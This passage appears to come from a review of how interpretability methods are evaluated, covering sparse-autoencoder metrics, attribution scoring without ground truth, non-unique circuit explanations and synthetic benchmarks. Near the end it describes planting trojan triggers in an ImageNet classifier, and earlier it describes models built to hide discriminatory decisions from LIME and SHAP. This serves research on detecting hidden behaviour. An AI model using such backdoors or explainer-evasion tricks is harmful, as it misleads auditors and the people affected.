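Sparse probing tracked the recovery of directions fairly well. Its agreement with F1 was weaker, partly because the classifier sets a separate threshold for each latent and so doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. Sparse probing also distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. On single features with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99 per cent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

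TPP had almost no correlation with MCC when it removed ten latents. Chanin treats ten as the standard setting, though Karvonen and colleagues concentrated on 20. As a control, he ran TPP on rarer features, for which the SAEs were too small to have latents. A good metric should be unrelated to SAE quality on these features, but TPP's correlation with MCC rose to 0.42.

At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got higher SCR scores than the oracle, an SAE that was perfect by construction, although SCR looks acceptable if we leave the oracle out. When the test removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

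The fixed number of removals may explain this. Suppose a good SAE represents gender with one latent and a worse SAE spreads it over ten. Removing ten latents from the worse SAE removes only gender. Removing ten from the good SAE removes the gender latent and nine others, some of which may help identify the profession. The good SAE then gets a lower score because it represents gender more compactly. Removing 500 of 4,096 latents would make the problem worse.

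Chanin repeated the comparison on three modified versions of the synthetic data, in which features were more common, less common or more variable in strength. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But each version had only five trained SAEs, so one or two changes in their order could change the correlation a lot. The correlation for sparse probing on single features ranged from 0 to 1, and Chanin attributes the zero correlation to an unusual relation between sparsity and MCC in that version of the data.

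TPP did better on these versions. When he included the damaged SAEs and the oracle, its correlations were between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the original data. But those four made up almost half of each new group of nine, and telling a perfect SAE from a ruined one is easier than ranking ordinary ones. The near-zero result on the original data is a good reason to distrust TPP's standard setting, but it may not hold for every distribution of features.

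### Damaged SAEs on a real model

An SAE for a language model can be damaged on purpose too. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also made an SAE with random weights. In both cases we know that the SAE is bad without knowing the features of Gemma:

| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
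|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation did not detect the shuffled decoder at all, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR and TPP did detect it, even though they ranked SAEs poorly on synthetic data. A metric that exposes a broken SAE can therefore still be bad at identifying the better of two working ones.

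MCC would also miss the shuffled decoder, because it depends only on the set of directions, and shuffling changes only which latent has which direction. Sparse probing uses only the encoder and MCC only the decoder, so the correlation between their scores depends on training having improved the encoder and decoder together. F1 would reveal the mismatch because it depends on both.

An SAE with random weights, which had learned nothing, also scored well above zero. It got 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents and 0.694 on automated interpretation, close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "no".

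### Noise and training

A score should also stay the same when a researcher measures the same SAE twice. Chanin ran each metric five times on one SAE for Gemma, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as the texts in the test. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can reliably separate them:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

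The factor 2.78 allows for the uncertainty of estimating s from only five runs. For sparse probing with one latent, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced it to 0.004. For TPP with ten latents removed, s was 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference was about 0.04, which is more than the SAE's whole score of 0.025.

RAVEL's overall score varied very little, but its two parts each varied almost twenty times as much. The parts must therefore have moved in opposite directions. In runs where the mask changed the intended fact more often, it also disturbed other facts more. Researchers who report only one part could easily mistake this variation between runs for a difference between SAEs.

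Two of the metrics, SCR and TPP, could also fall during training. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents removed, both metrics fell for all four SAEs. With ten removed, TPP rose, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. He takes these declines as a clear sign that the metrics are wrong.

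That inference assumes that the SAEs' features kept improving, which nobody can check on Gemma. Their reconstructions did improve, but that doesn't guarantee better features. On synthetic data, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. The inference is more convincing for SCR with 500 latents removed, because the synthetic experiment independently found that better SAEs scored lower at that setting.

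Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four, so Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven clearly reflected the differences between the four designs, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. With SCR at its standard setting, a different design scored highest for each seed. The average correlation between metrics fell from 0.44 on very different SAEs to 0.08 on these.

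Reconstruction error was the steadiest score, which would make it an attractive target for someone trying to improve an SAE. But a steady score can still measure the wrong thing, and only a comparison with known features can reveal that.

### Judging attributions without an answer key

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, looked for ways to score feature attributions without a known answer. They objected to planted objects because a network may not use an image in the way its designers expect, and proposed four metrics that need none. One metric compares a heatmap's highest or lowest scores with estimated Shapley values, which they treat as the correct attributions. This metric does have a ground truth, but it comes from a definition and depends on how hidden pixels are filled in. They replace those pixels with an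 average colour.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with AXE, a metric for tabular data meant to help choose between explanations that disagree. In one example, four attribution methods explain why a network classified a person as diabetic. SHAP counts the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counts it as evidence in favour.

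They begin with three principles for any metric of this kind:

1. It should allow the best explanation to differ from one row of the table to another.
2. It should allow the best explanation to change when the model changes.
3. It should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

The first two principles are aimed at fixed answer keys. Some benchmarks use the weights of a linear model as the correct explanation for every row and check only whether an explanation ranks the features in the right order. This check treats weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the same as weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other. This is a fair criticism of those benchmarks, but not of answer keys in general. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value in that row gives a separate answer for each row, and a benchmark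 can compare the sizes of scores as well as their order.

The third principle targets metrics that alter a feature and measure the change in the output. Rawal and colleagues point out that LIME and similar methods produce their explanations in much the same way. A metric that measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output on altered rows will favour methods designed to fit those rows.

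AXE uses only rows already in the table. For each prediction, it takes the n features the explanation ranks highest and finds the k rows most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of rows for which this prediction is right. In the diabetes example, with four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

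A simpler example shows why this can work. Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. We want to explain its output at (2, 2). If an explanation ranks x₁ first, the neighbours all have x₁ close to 2, so the model outputs 1 for all of them and AXE predicts correctly. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the model outputs 1 for only about half of them. Nudging x₁ slightly would not change the output, so a metric that relies on small changes could not distinguish the two explanations. It would have to move x₁ by about 2, which often produces a point unlike any in the data.

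### What validates a metric that needs no answer?

The main test of AXE used models that conceal discrimination. Following an earlier attack, such a model bases its real decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but uses a harmless one on the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP generates. Those methods then identify the harmless feature as decisive. Rawal and colleagues built ten of these models from data on credit and criminal justice and compared explanations that named the protected feature with those that named a harmless "foil".

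AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false one for all ten models. A metric that altered the most important feature failed on three of them, and one that altered the least important feature failed on seven. On one credit model, AXE gave the true explanation a score of 1.00 and the false one 0.68.

The result is impressive, but Rawal and colleagues could count AXE's choices as correct only because they knew which feature each model had been made to use. AXE can run without a ground truth, but checking its scores still requires models for which the truth is known.

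The test also leaves out an important case, the table with the copied column, where the model reads x₂ and x₁ always equals x₂. If an explanation names x₁, AXE looks for rows with the same x₁. Those rows also have the same x₂, so the model gives them the same output and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. Only a row where x₁ and x₂ differ could expose the error, and the third principle rules out such unrealistic rows.

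This matters to a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race. If an applicant's postcode almost determines their race, AXE will score an explanation that attributes the decision to postcode almost as highly as one that attributes it to race, whichever the model uses. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict the model's output on ordinary data, which is the purpose Rawal and colleagues have in mind.

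## Is there a single correct answer to find?

A benchmark that scores explanations against a planted answer assumes that only one explanation is right. That assumption can be false even for a function simple enough to work out by hand.

### Dividing the credit for a minimum

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. An attribution method has to divide this rise between x₁ and x₂.

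The straight line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input runs through the points (α, 3α). Since x₁ is always the smaller of the two, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 1 dα = 1, IG₂ = (3 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0 dα = 0.

The Shapley-Shubik method, a version of the Shapley value, changes the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises only when x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

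Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three saddles, enough for one bicycle. Integrated gradients credits only the frame, because frames remain the bottleneck as both stocks grow in proportion. This helps a manager deciding what to buy next, since only another frame would allow a second bicycle. Shapley-Shubik credits both parts equally because neither is useful without the other, which might suit two suppliers splitting the proceeds. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The choice of question is subjective, but once someone has chosen it, the arithmetic gives one answer.

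Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, note that researchers have not agreed on what makes an attribution correct. They start with very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose attributions for those, and build up to more complicated models. Different choices for the boxes lead to several existing methods. One choice scores an input by the model's average output when that input is known and the others can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If we shrink the example to fit this range, so that the input is (1/3, 1), the three methods rank the inputs in three different ways:

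| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0 | effect of each input as both grow in proportion |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.17 | 0.17 | effect of switching inputs on one at a time |
| Average output | 0.28 | 0.50 | expected output when only this input is known |

Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It calls the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed" because the methods rest on different assumptions. But a method can still be wrong by its own definition, like the faulty version of DeepLIFT in the Captum library. A benchmark can expose such an error only if its answer key and the method address the same question.

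### Inputs that only cancel noise

A harder dispute concerns what statisticians call suppressor variables, inputs that are useless alone but improve a prediction when combined with others. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-input version of the earlier ROAR example. The inputs are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where the label z is 1 or −1 and η is random noise. The best model is again x₁ − x₂, which requires x₂ even though x₂ alone contains no information about the label.

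Suppose z is 1 and η is 3, so the inputs are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3. The forcing version of the Shapley value, which varies the hidden inputs independently of the known ones, gives the same scores. The conditioning version gives both inputs positive scores. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the expected output is 0 when only x₂ is known, 0.42 when only x₁ is known and 1 when both are. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives 0.71 to x₁ and 0.29 to x₂.

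Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, the plain gradient and several other methods also credit suppressors, as do simple deletion tests. The Pattern method gives x₂ no credit. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which in this example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that x₂ should not count as important. It proposes that a method should give a non-zero score only to features statistically associated with the label, because people may otherwise draw the wrong conclusions from the scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that older people are more at risk, and a researcher may start looking for a link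 that doesn't exist. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model might mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes a sex-related distortion from another input.

*Feature salience* (2026) applies the argument to watermarks in photographs. If a watermark is equally common in both classes, a network may use its pixels only to subtract it from the image. In that case, a heatmap that highlights the watermark does not reveal a shortcut, and an engineer who tried to correct the network might make it worse.

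The obvious reply is that the model does use x₂. If the sensor that measures x₂ breaks, the predictions will get worse, and an engineer needs to know that. Chen and colleagues do not discuss suppressors, but they consider attributions that are true to the model best for most applications.

Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. They point out that the noise doesn't affect the output x₁ − x₂. If η rises by 1 in the world, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. But if somebody adds 1 to only the x₂ column of the table, the output falls by 1. The doctor is asking about patients and the engineer is asking about the model's inputs, so both answers can be right.

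Requiring an association with the label can also rule out informative variables. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that combinations of variables can carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips and the label records whether they differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the label, so a method that follows the rule must give both a score of zero, although together they determine the label. This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, who mention discovering interacting genes as one purpose of explanation.

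They accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses. Their argument therefore doesn't show that crediting x₂ is always a mistake, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

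### Many circuits in one network

Explanations of a mechanism might be less ambiguous, because researchers can look inside the network and intervene on its parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

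They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because we have to choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron computes "or", but if only those above 0.7 do, it computes "and".

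These interpretations only had to match the activations in normal runs. In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and checked where the network might implement it, using interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. For both, they found ways to assign the algorithm's variables to neurons that passed every swap test, 159 in total, so the causal tests did not single out one explanation either.

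As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the practical problem, since two circuits count as different even if only one connection differs. A researcher could prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

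XOR is also unusually easy to fit, because an explanation has to match only four combinations of inputs. When the networks had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, which may rule out many alternative explanations, but it also has far more components that could form them. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

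### Mappings that do the computation themselves

In a large model, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, they take this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

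Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof requires a few further conditions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, that for each output every layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough layers for the algorithm's steps. A powerful enough map can then recover the original input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable from that input, and produce activations that make the network give the required answer.

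Their experiments show that such maps can be trained in practice. They used indirect object identification, the task with Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it passed 100 per cent of the swap tests on language models with random weights. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation.

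Linear maps, which researchers normally use, were much less permissive. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's ability. That is a practical reason to prefer them, but they may miss variables that the network doesn't store in linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

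### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are ambiguous in a more familiar way, because their training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

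For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared. For smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42 per cent. Some of the unshared latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict fairly well when it would fire. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to it and seemed to do something unrelated.

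The model could still have a definite set of features. Suppose it has 1,000, and each SAE finds a random 300 of them. Two SAEs would then share about 30 per cent of their latents, even though every latent was correct. But if SAEs found features at random like this and overlapped by 42 per cent, only about 1 per cent of one SAE's latents would be absent from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in one were absent from the other eight. Either some real features are much harder to find than others, or many of the latents are products of a particular training run.

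The overlap between seeds rose with longer training, fell as the SAEs got larger, and was higher for the older SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. But agreement between seeds would not prove that the features are real, because SAEs trained in the same way can have the same errors. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

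### Does building the model settle the matter?

The builder of a model knows which program it was meant to follow, but another description may fit the same weights. Consider a hand-built network for XOR with inputs a and b:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), score = h₁ − 2h₂.

It answers "yes" if the score is above 1/2.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
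| one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Suppose the builder thinks of h₁ as a counter, from which the network subtracts 2 when both inputs are 1. A researcher who didn't know this might describe h₁ as "or" and h₂ as "and", with the answer "yes" when the first is true and the second is false. Both descriptions correctly predict the answer after any swap of h₁ or h₂. For example, if the inputs are 0 and 1 but h₁ takes its value from a run where both are 1, the score is 2 and the answer is "yes". The builder's description predicts this because 2 − 0 is above 1/2, and the researcher's does because "or" is true and "and" is false. If the answer key contained only the builder's description, the researcher's would count as wrong.

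In this case the descriptions agree on which units matter and differ only in detail, and the raw score of 2 shows that h₁ distinguishes one from two. Building a model therefore settles which units matter more firmly than it settles what they compute. A benchmark such as InterpBench, which scores components and connections, has a firmer answer key than one that would score descriptions of what the components compute. InterpBench's strict interchange training also removes many rival circuits by stopping other components from affecting the output. But a circuit with an idle component added would still reproduce the behaviour, so the key needs a rule that the smallest circuit is the right one.

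Planted features can be ambiguous too. In the earlier example of "dog" and its four breeds, each activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for "dog" and one for the breed. An SAE could instead learn four latents, each pointing along "dog" plus one breed. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent instead of two, so training that rewards sparsity would favour this solution. But each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "dog" and with its breed, so at the threshold of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used, the SAE would have recovered none of the five features. Adding dogs of no particular breed to the data would favour a separate latent for "dog". The builder can reduce the ambiguity only by choosing data that distinguish the planted features from the alternatives.

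### Prediction instead of uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed view, in which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. They draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Likewise, an engineer can use either description of the XOR network to predict what will happen if h₁ is switched off.

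Researchers can apply this standard to natural models, because they don't need the correct explanation to check whether an intervention has the predicted effect. Benchmarks could also treat alternative explanations more fairly by accepting any that predicts the results of interventions as well as the builder's own.

But successful prediction can be too easy to achieve. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues perfectly predicted the results of swaps in networks with random weights, even on sentences not used in training. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training data, which suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should be a crucial part of such tests.

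How new the inputs must be depends on the purpose. Either column is enough to predict the copied-column model's output on ordinary rows, but anyone who must guarantee the model's behaviour when the columns differ needs to know which one it uses.

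## Does success or failure on a built model tell us about an ordinary one?

People who use ACDC want to know which parts of a language model carry out a task. InterpBench shows that ACDC ranks the edges of planted circuits well, but this helps them only if the language model resembles the built models in the ways that affect how well ACDC works. Planting a circuit lets researchers check whether an explanation of the test model is right, but they then have to ask whether the test model is like the natural one.

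To remove the second doubt completely, researchers would have to show that a semi-synthetic transformer works the way a natural one does. That would require knowing how the natural one works, which is the knowledge they lack. If they had it, they could test ACDC on the natural model directly.

Builders of synthetic models can match the properties of real models that they can measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their synthetic activations an average length of 28, like those in one layer of Pythia 160M. But very different sets of features can produce the same length. If 34 nearly perpendicular features are active, each with a strength of 4.8, the length is √34 × 4.8, or about 28. The length is also about 28 if 136 such features are active at half that strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, or how much these overlap and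 correlate. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in natural networks that they haven't thought to include.

Changing the training doesn't remove the difficulty. A network that learns freely may learn a different algorithm from the one its builders expected, but training it to follow their algorithm may produce a mechanism that ordinary training never would.

Defenders of built models can fairly reply that this is still progress. Someone who claims to have found a circuit in GPT-2 has to rule out a badly chosen threshold, a misleading type of ablation, a rival circuit and luck. In a built model, the correct circuit is known, so researchers can detect a wrong one whatever caused the error, and the main remaining question is whether the model is realistic enough. But scores on such benchmarks mean less than accuracy on ImageNet does. ImageNet's test photographs are of the same kind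 as its training photographs, whereas InterpBench's transformers are not a sample of the language models people want to explain. A method's score can therefore improve because the method better suits the way the benchmark's models were built.

A built model may also be a useful test without fully resembling an ordinary one. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Grace Lindsay (2022) argues that a system for testing a neuroscience tool only has to satisfy the assumptions built into that tool. The same analysis can be useful for two species that perform the same task, even if it shows that their brains work differently.

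By this standard, sums of a few known directions are a fair test for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which assumes that activations have this form. The result carries over to a language model only if the model's activations also have this form and no other difference from the synthetic data affects the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' results show how much the second condition matters, since TopK's large advantage on their synthetic features disappeared on a language model.

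### When failure counts against a method

Neither group of builders claims that its benchmark is fully realistic. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small models won't give faithful results on leading language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume linear features, so a type of SAE that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to work on a real model.

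This argument is sensible if the built model is easier in every respect that affects the method. InterpBench's models are mostly easier, since they have few components and only one task each. But they have unusually small gradients and components that contribute constants, which can distort the results of methods that rely on gradients or zero ablation. A method could fail because of these peculiarities and still work on a natural model.

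Some invented numbers show how much such an artefact matters. Suppose half of all proposed methods work on natural models, and 60 per cent of those that don't work fail the test. In the first row below, only 10 per cent of the working methods fail it. In the second, an artefact raises that to 40 per cent.

| | Working methods that fail the test | Chance that a failing method is bad | Chance that a passing method works |
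|---|---|---|---|
| Without the artefact | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| With the artefact | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The defenders are right that failure is stronger evidence than success when there is no artefact, but when there is one, a failure raises our estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. Researchers can check for an artefact by changing the property they suspect of causing it and repeating the test. For example, they could stop training InterpBench models earlier, confirm that the gradients are larger, and see whether the ranking of the gradient-based methods changes. Until someone does this, a gradient-based method's poor score on InterpBench is weak evidence about language models.

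A failure on a built model can also refute a general rule, even if the model is nothing like the ordinary one. In Lindsay's example, neuroscientists had long assumed that neurons that respond selectively to one kind of stimulus were important for a brain region's function. In artificial networks, selectivity mattered much less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Anyone who infers importance from selectivity now needs a reason specific to brains, though selective neurons may still be important there.

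Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs struggled on SynthSAEBench even though every feature in it is linear. SAEs can therefore fail without non-linear features, which are often suggested as a reason for their poor results on language models. Non-linear features may still contribute to those results, alongside whatever causes the failures on SynthSAEBench.

The improved SAEs that coding agents later designed for SynthSAEBench make this easier to investigate. If the same changes don't help on language models, it becomes more likely that the cause is something missing from the synthetic data. Chanin's mixed first results are too little evidence to decide between the explanations.

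### What a passing score takes for granted

A passing score depends on the builder's assumptions, and for SAEs the most important is that each feature is a direction. Gupta and colleagues note that some features in natural networks seem to be circular instead. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle in its activations:

a = cos(2πk/7) d₁ + sin(2πk/7) d₂,

where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions. An SAE could learn seven latents, each pointing at one day. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, and each latent would detect its day without error. But suppose the model works out what day comes three days after Monday by turning the point three sevenths of the way round the circle. A list of seven separate features leaves out the angle, which is the quantity the model computes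 with. The only hint of it is that latents for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

SynthSAEBench contains no circular features, so an SAE could score perfectly on it and still describe one in this misleading way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add other geometries, including features that span curved surfaces. They suggest building synthetic data under several hypotheses and checking which one makes SAEs train most like they do on language models. The benchmark would then help researchers learn what natural features look like, rather than assume it.

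InterpBench's models perform one task each and have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to evaluate SAEs. SynthSAEBench has superposition but no circuits, because it generates activations without a network that uses them. A method could therefore pass both tests without ever having to trace a circuit built from overlapping features.

Lindsay sees a more general danger in testing methods on systems whose mechanism is already known. Researchers may steer the analysis towards the known answer and then credit the method with finding it. If they also choose simple test systems, they may end up with methods that find only the kinds of mechanism people already expect. She therefore prefers tests on trained networks whose mechanism nobody knows. Researchers would use the method to form a hypothesis about such a network, then test the hypothesis with new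 experiments.

This guards against methods that find only familiar mechanisms, but it can't measure how much a method missed, as a planted answer can. An experiment that confirms a hypothesis shows only that the method found something true. With planted answers, Tan and colleagues found that every circuit discovery method missed over 40 per cent of the true edges. The two kinds of test catch different errors, so a method that does well on both deserves more trust than one with only a high benchmark score.

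### Do synthetic results recur on language models?

The most direct evidence for transfer is that SAEs behave in similar ways on synthetic data and on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear on both:

- Matryoshka SAEs get good scores for the quality of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but have poor latents.
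- Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

They conclude that performance on their benchmark transfers to language models. The agreement between the two sets of rankings is some evidence for this, since a badly unrealistic data set could easily have produced different ones. But nobody knows a language model's true features, so the language model rankings rely on proxy metrics, several of which are unreliable. Matryoshka's lead on language models, for instance, came partly from SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin found least trustworthy. If the proxies rank the wrong SAEs highest, matching their rankings is not evidence that the data set is realistic.

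Some of the five patterns depend less on proxies. Researchers can measure reconstruction directly on any model, and they can compare latents with supervised classifiers on text that people have labelled. But the same pattern may have different causes in synthetic data and in a language model. On the synthetic data, latents may do worse than classifiers partly because a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero. On a language model, they may do worse because a human concept such as "this text is in French" doesn't correspond to a single feature.

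The patterns were also known before the benchmark existed, and reproducing known results is a weaker test than predicting one nobody has looked for. The finding that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features could supply such a prediction, but it would be hard to test on a language model because researchers can't vary the overlap while keeping the features the same.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

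Another approach is to plant a behaviour in a realistic network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, hidden associations that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. They took a ResNet-50 classifier already trained on ImageNet, altered or relabelled a small share of the images, and trained the classifier for two more passes through the data. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

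They planted four trojans of each of three types. The success rate is how often the trigger produced the planted answer on validation images:

| Type of trigger | Example | Training images affected, per trojan | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch | a smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92 to 98% |
| A visual style | the texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82 to 100% |
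| An object already in the photograph | a fork makes it answer "cicada" | about 1 in 1,500 | 31 to 43% |

The team tried to make the network learn the intended trigger. They blurred the edges of the patches so that it couldn't just learn to detect sharp borders. Some triggers were meant to work on only one kind of image, such as a green star that makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. For these, they also put the trigger on other kinds of image without changing the labels.

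The first test ran 16 feature attribution methods on images that contained a trigger patch, and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, even though they were given images that someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have.

The low scores suggest that a trigger is hard to spot in a heatmap, but they may understate how accurate the heatmaps are. Casper and colleagues knew which patch they had planted, but not which parts of it the network had learned to use. Their answer key marks the whole patch, which covers about 8 per cent of the image. If the network recognises the smiley from its eyes alone, a correct heatmap would highlight only the eyes and match the key poorly.

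Casper and colleagues also tested seven existing feature synthesis methods, which need no images containing the trigger. These methods construct new images, or patches to put on existing ones, that push the network towards a chosen answer. A person then tries to work out the trigger from the results, and the study compared the methods by how much they helped people do this. The best one used an image generator to create patches that kept their effect under various transformations. Overall, the synthesis methods did better than attribution despite having less information, but they left much room for improvement.

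Objects already in the photographs may be the most realistic triggers, because ordinary training produces similar associations. Casper and colleagues note that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to connect forks with food. But these trojans are the weakest. The fork failed to produce "cicada" in 69 per cent of cases, so a method that misses it may have missed only a weak association. The patches provide a clearer test, but networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly, so an accidental flaw may be harder to find.

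### Behaviours hidden in language models

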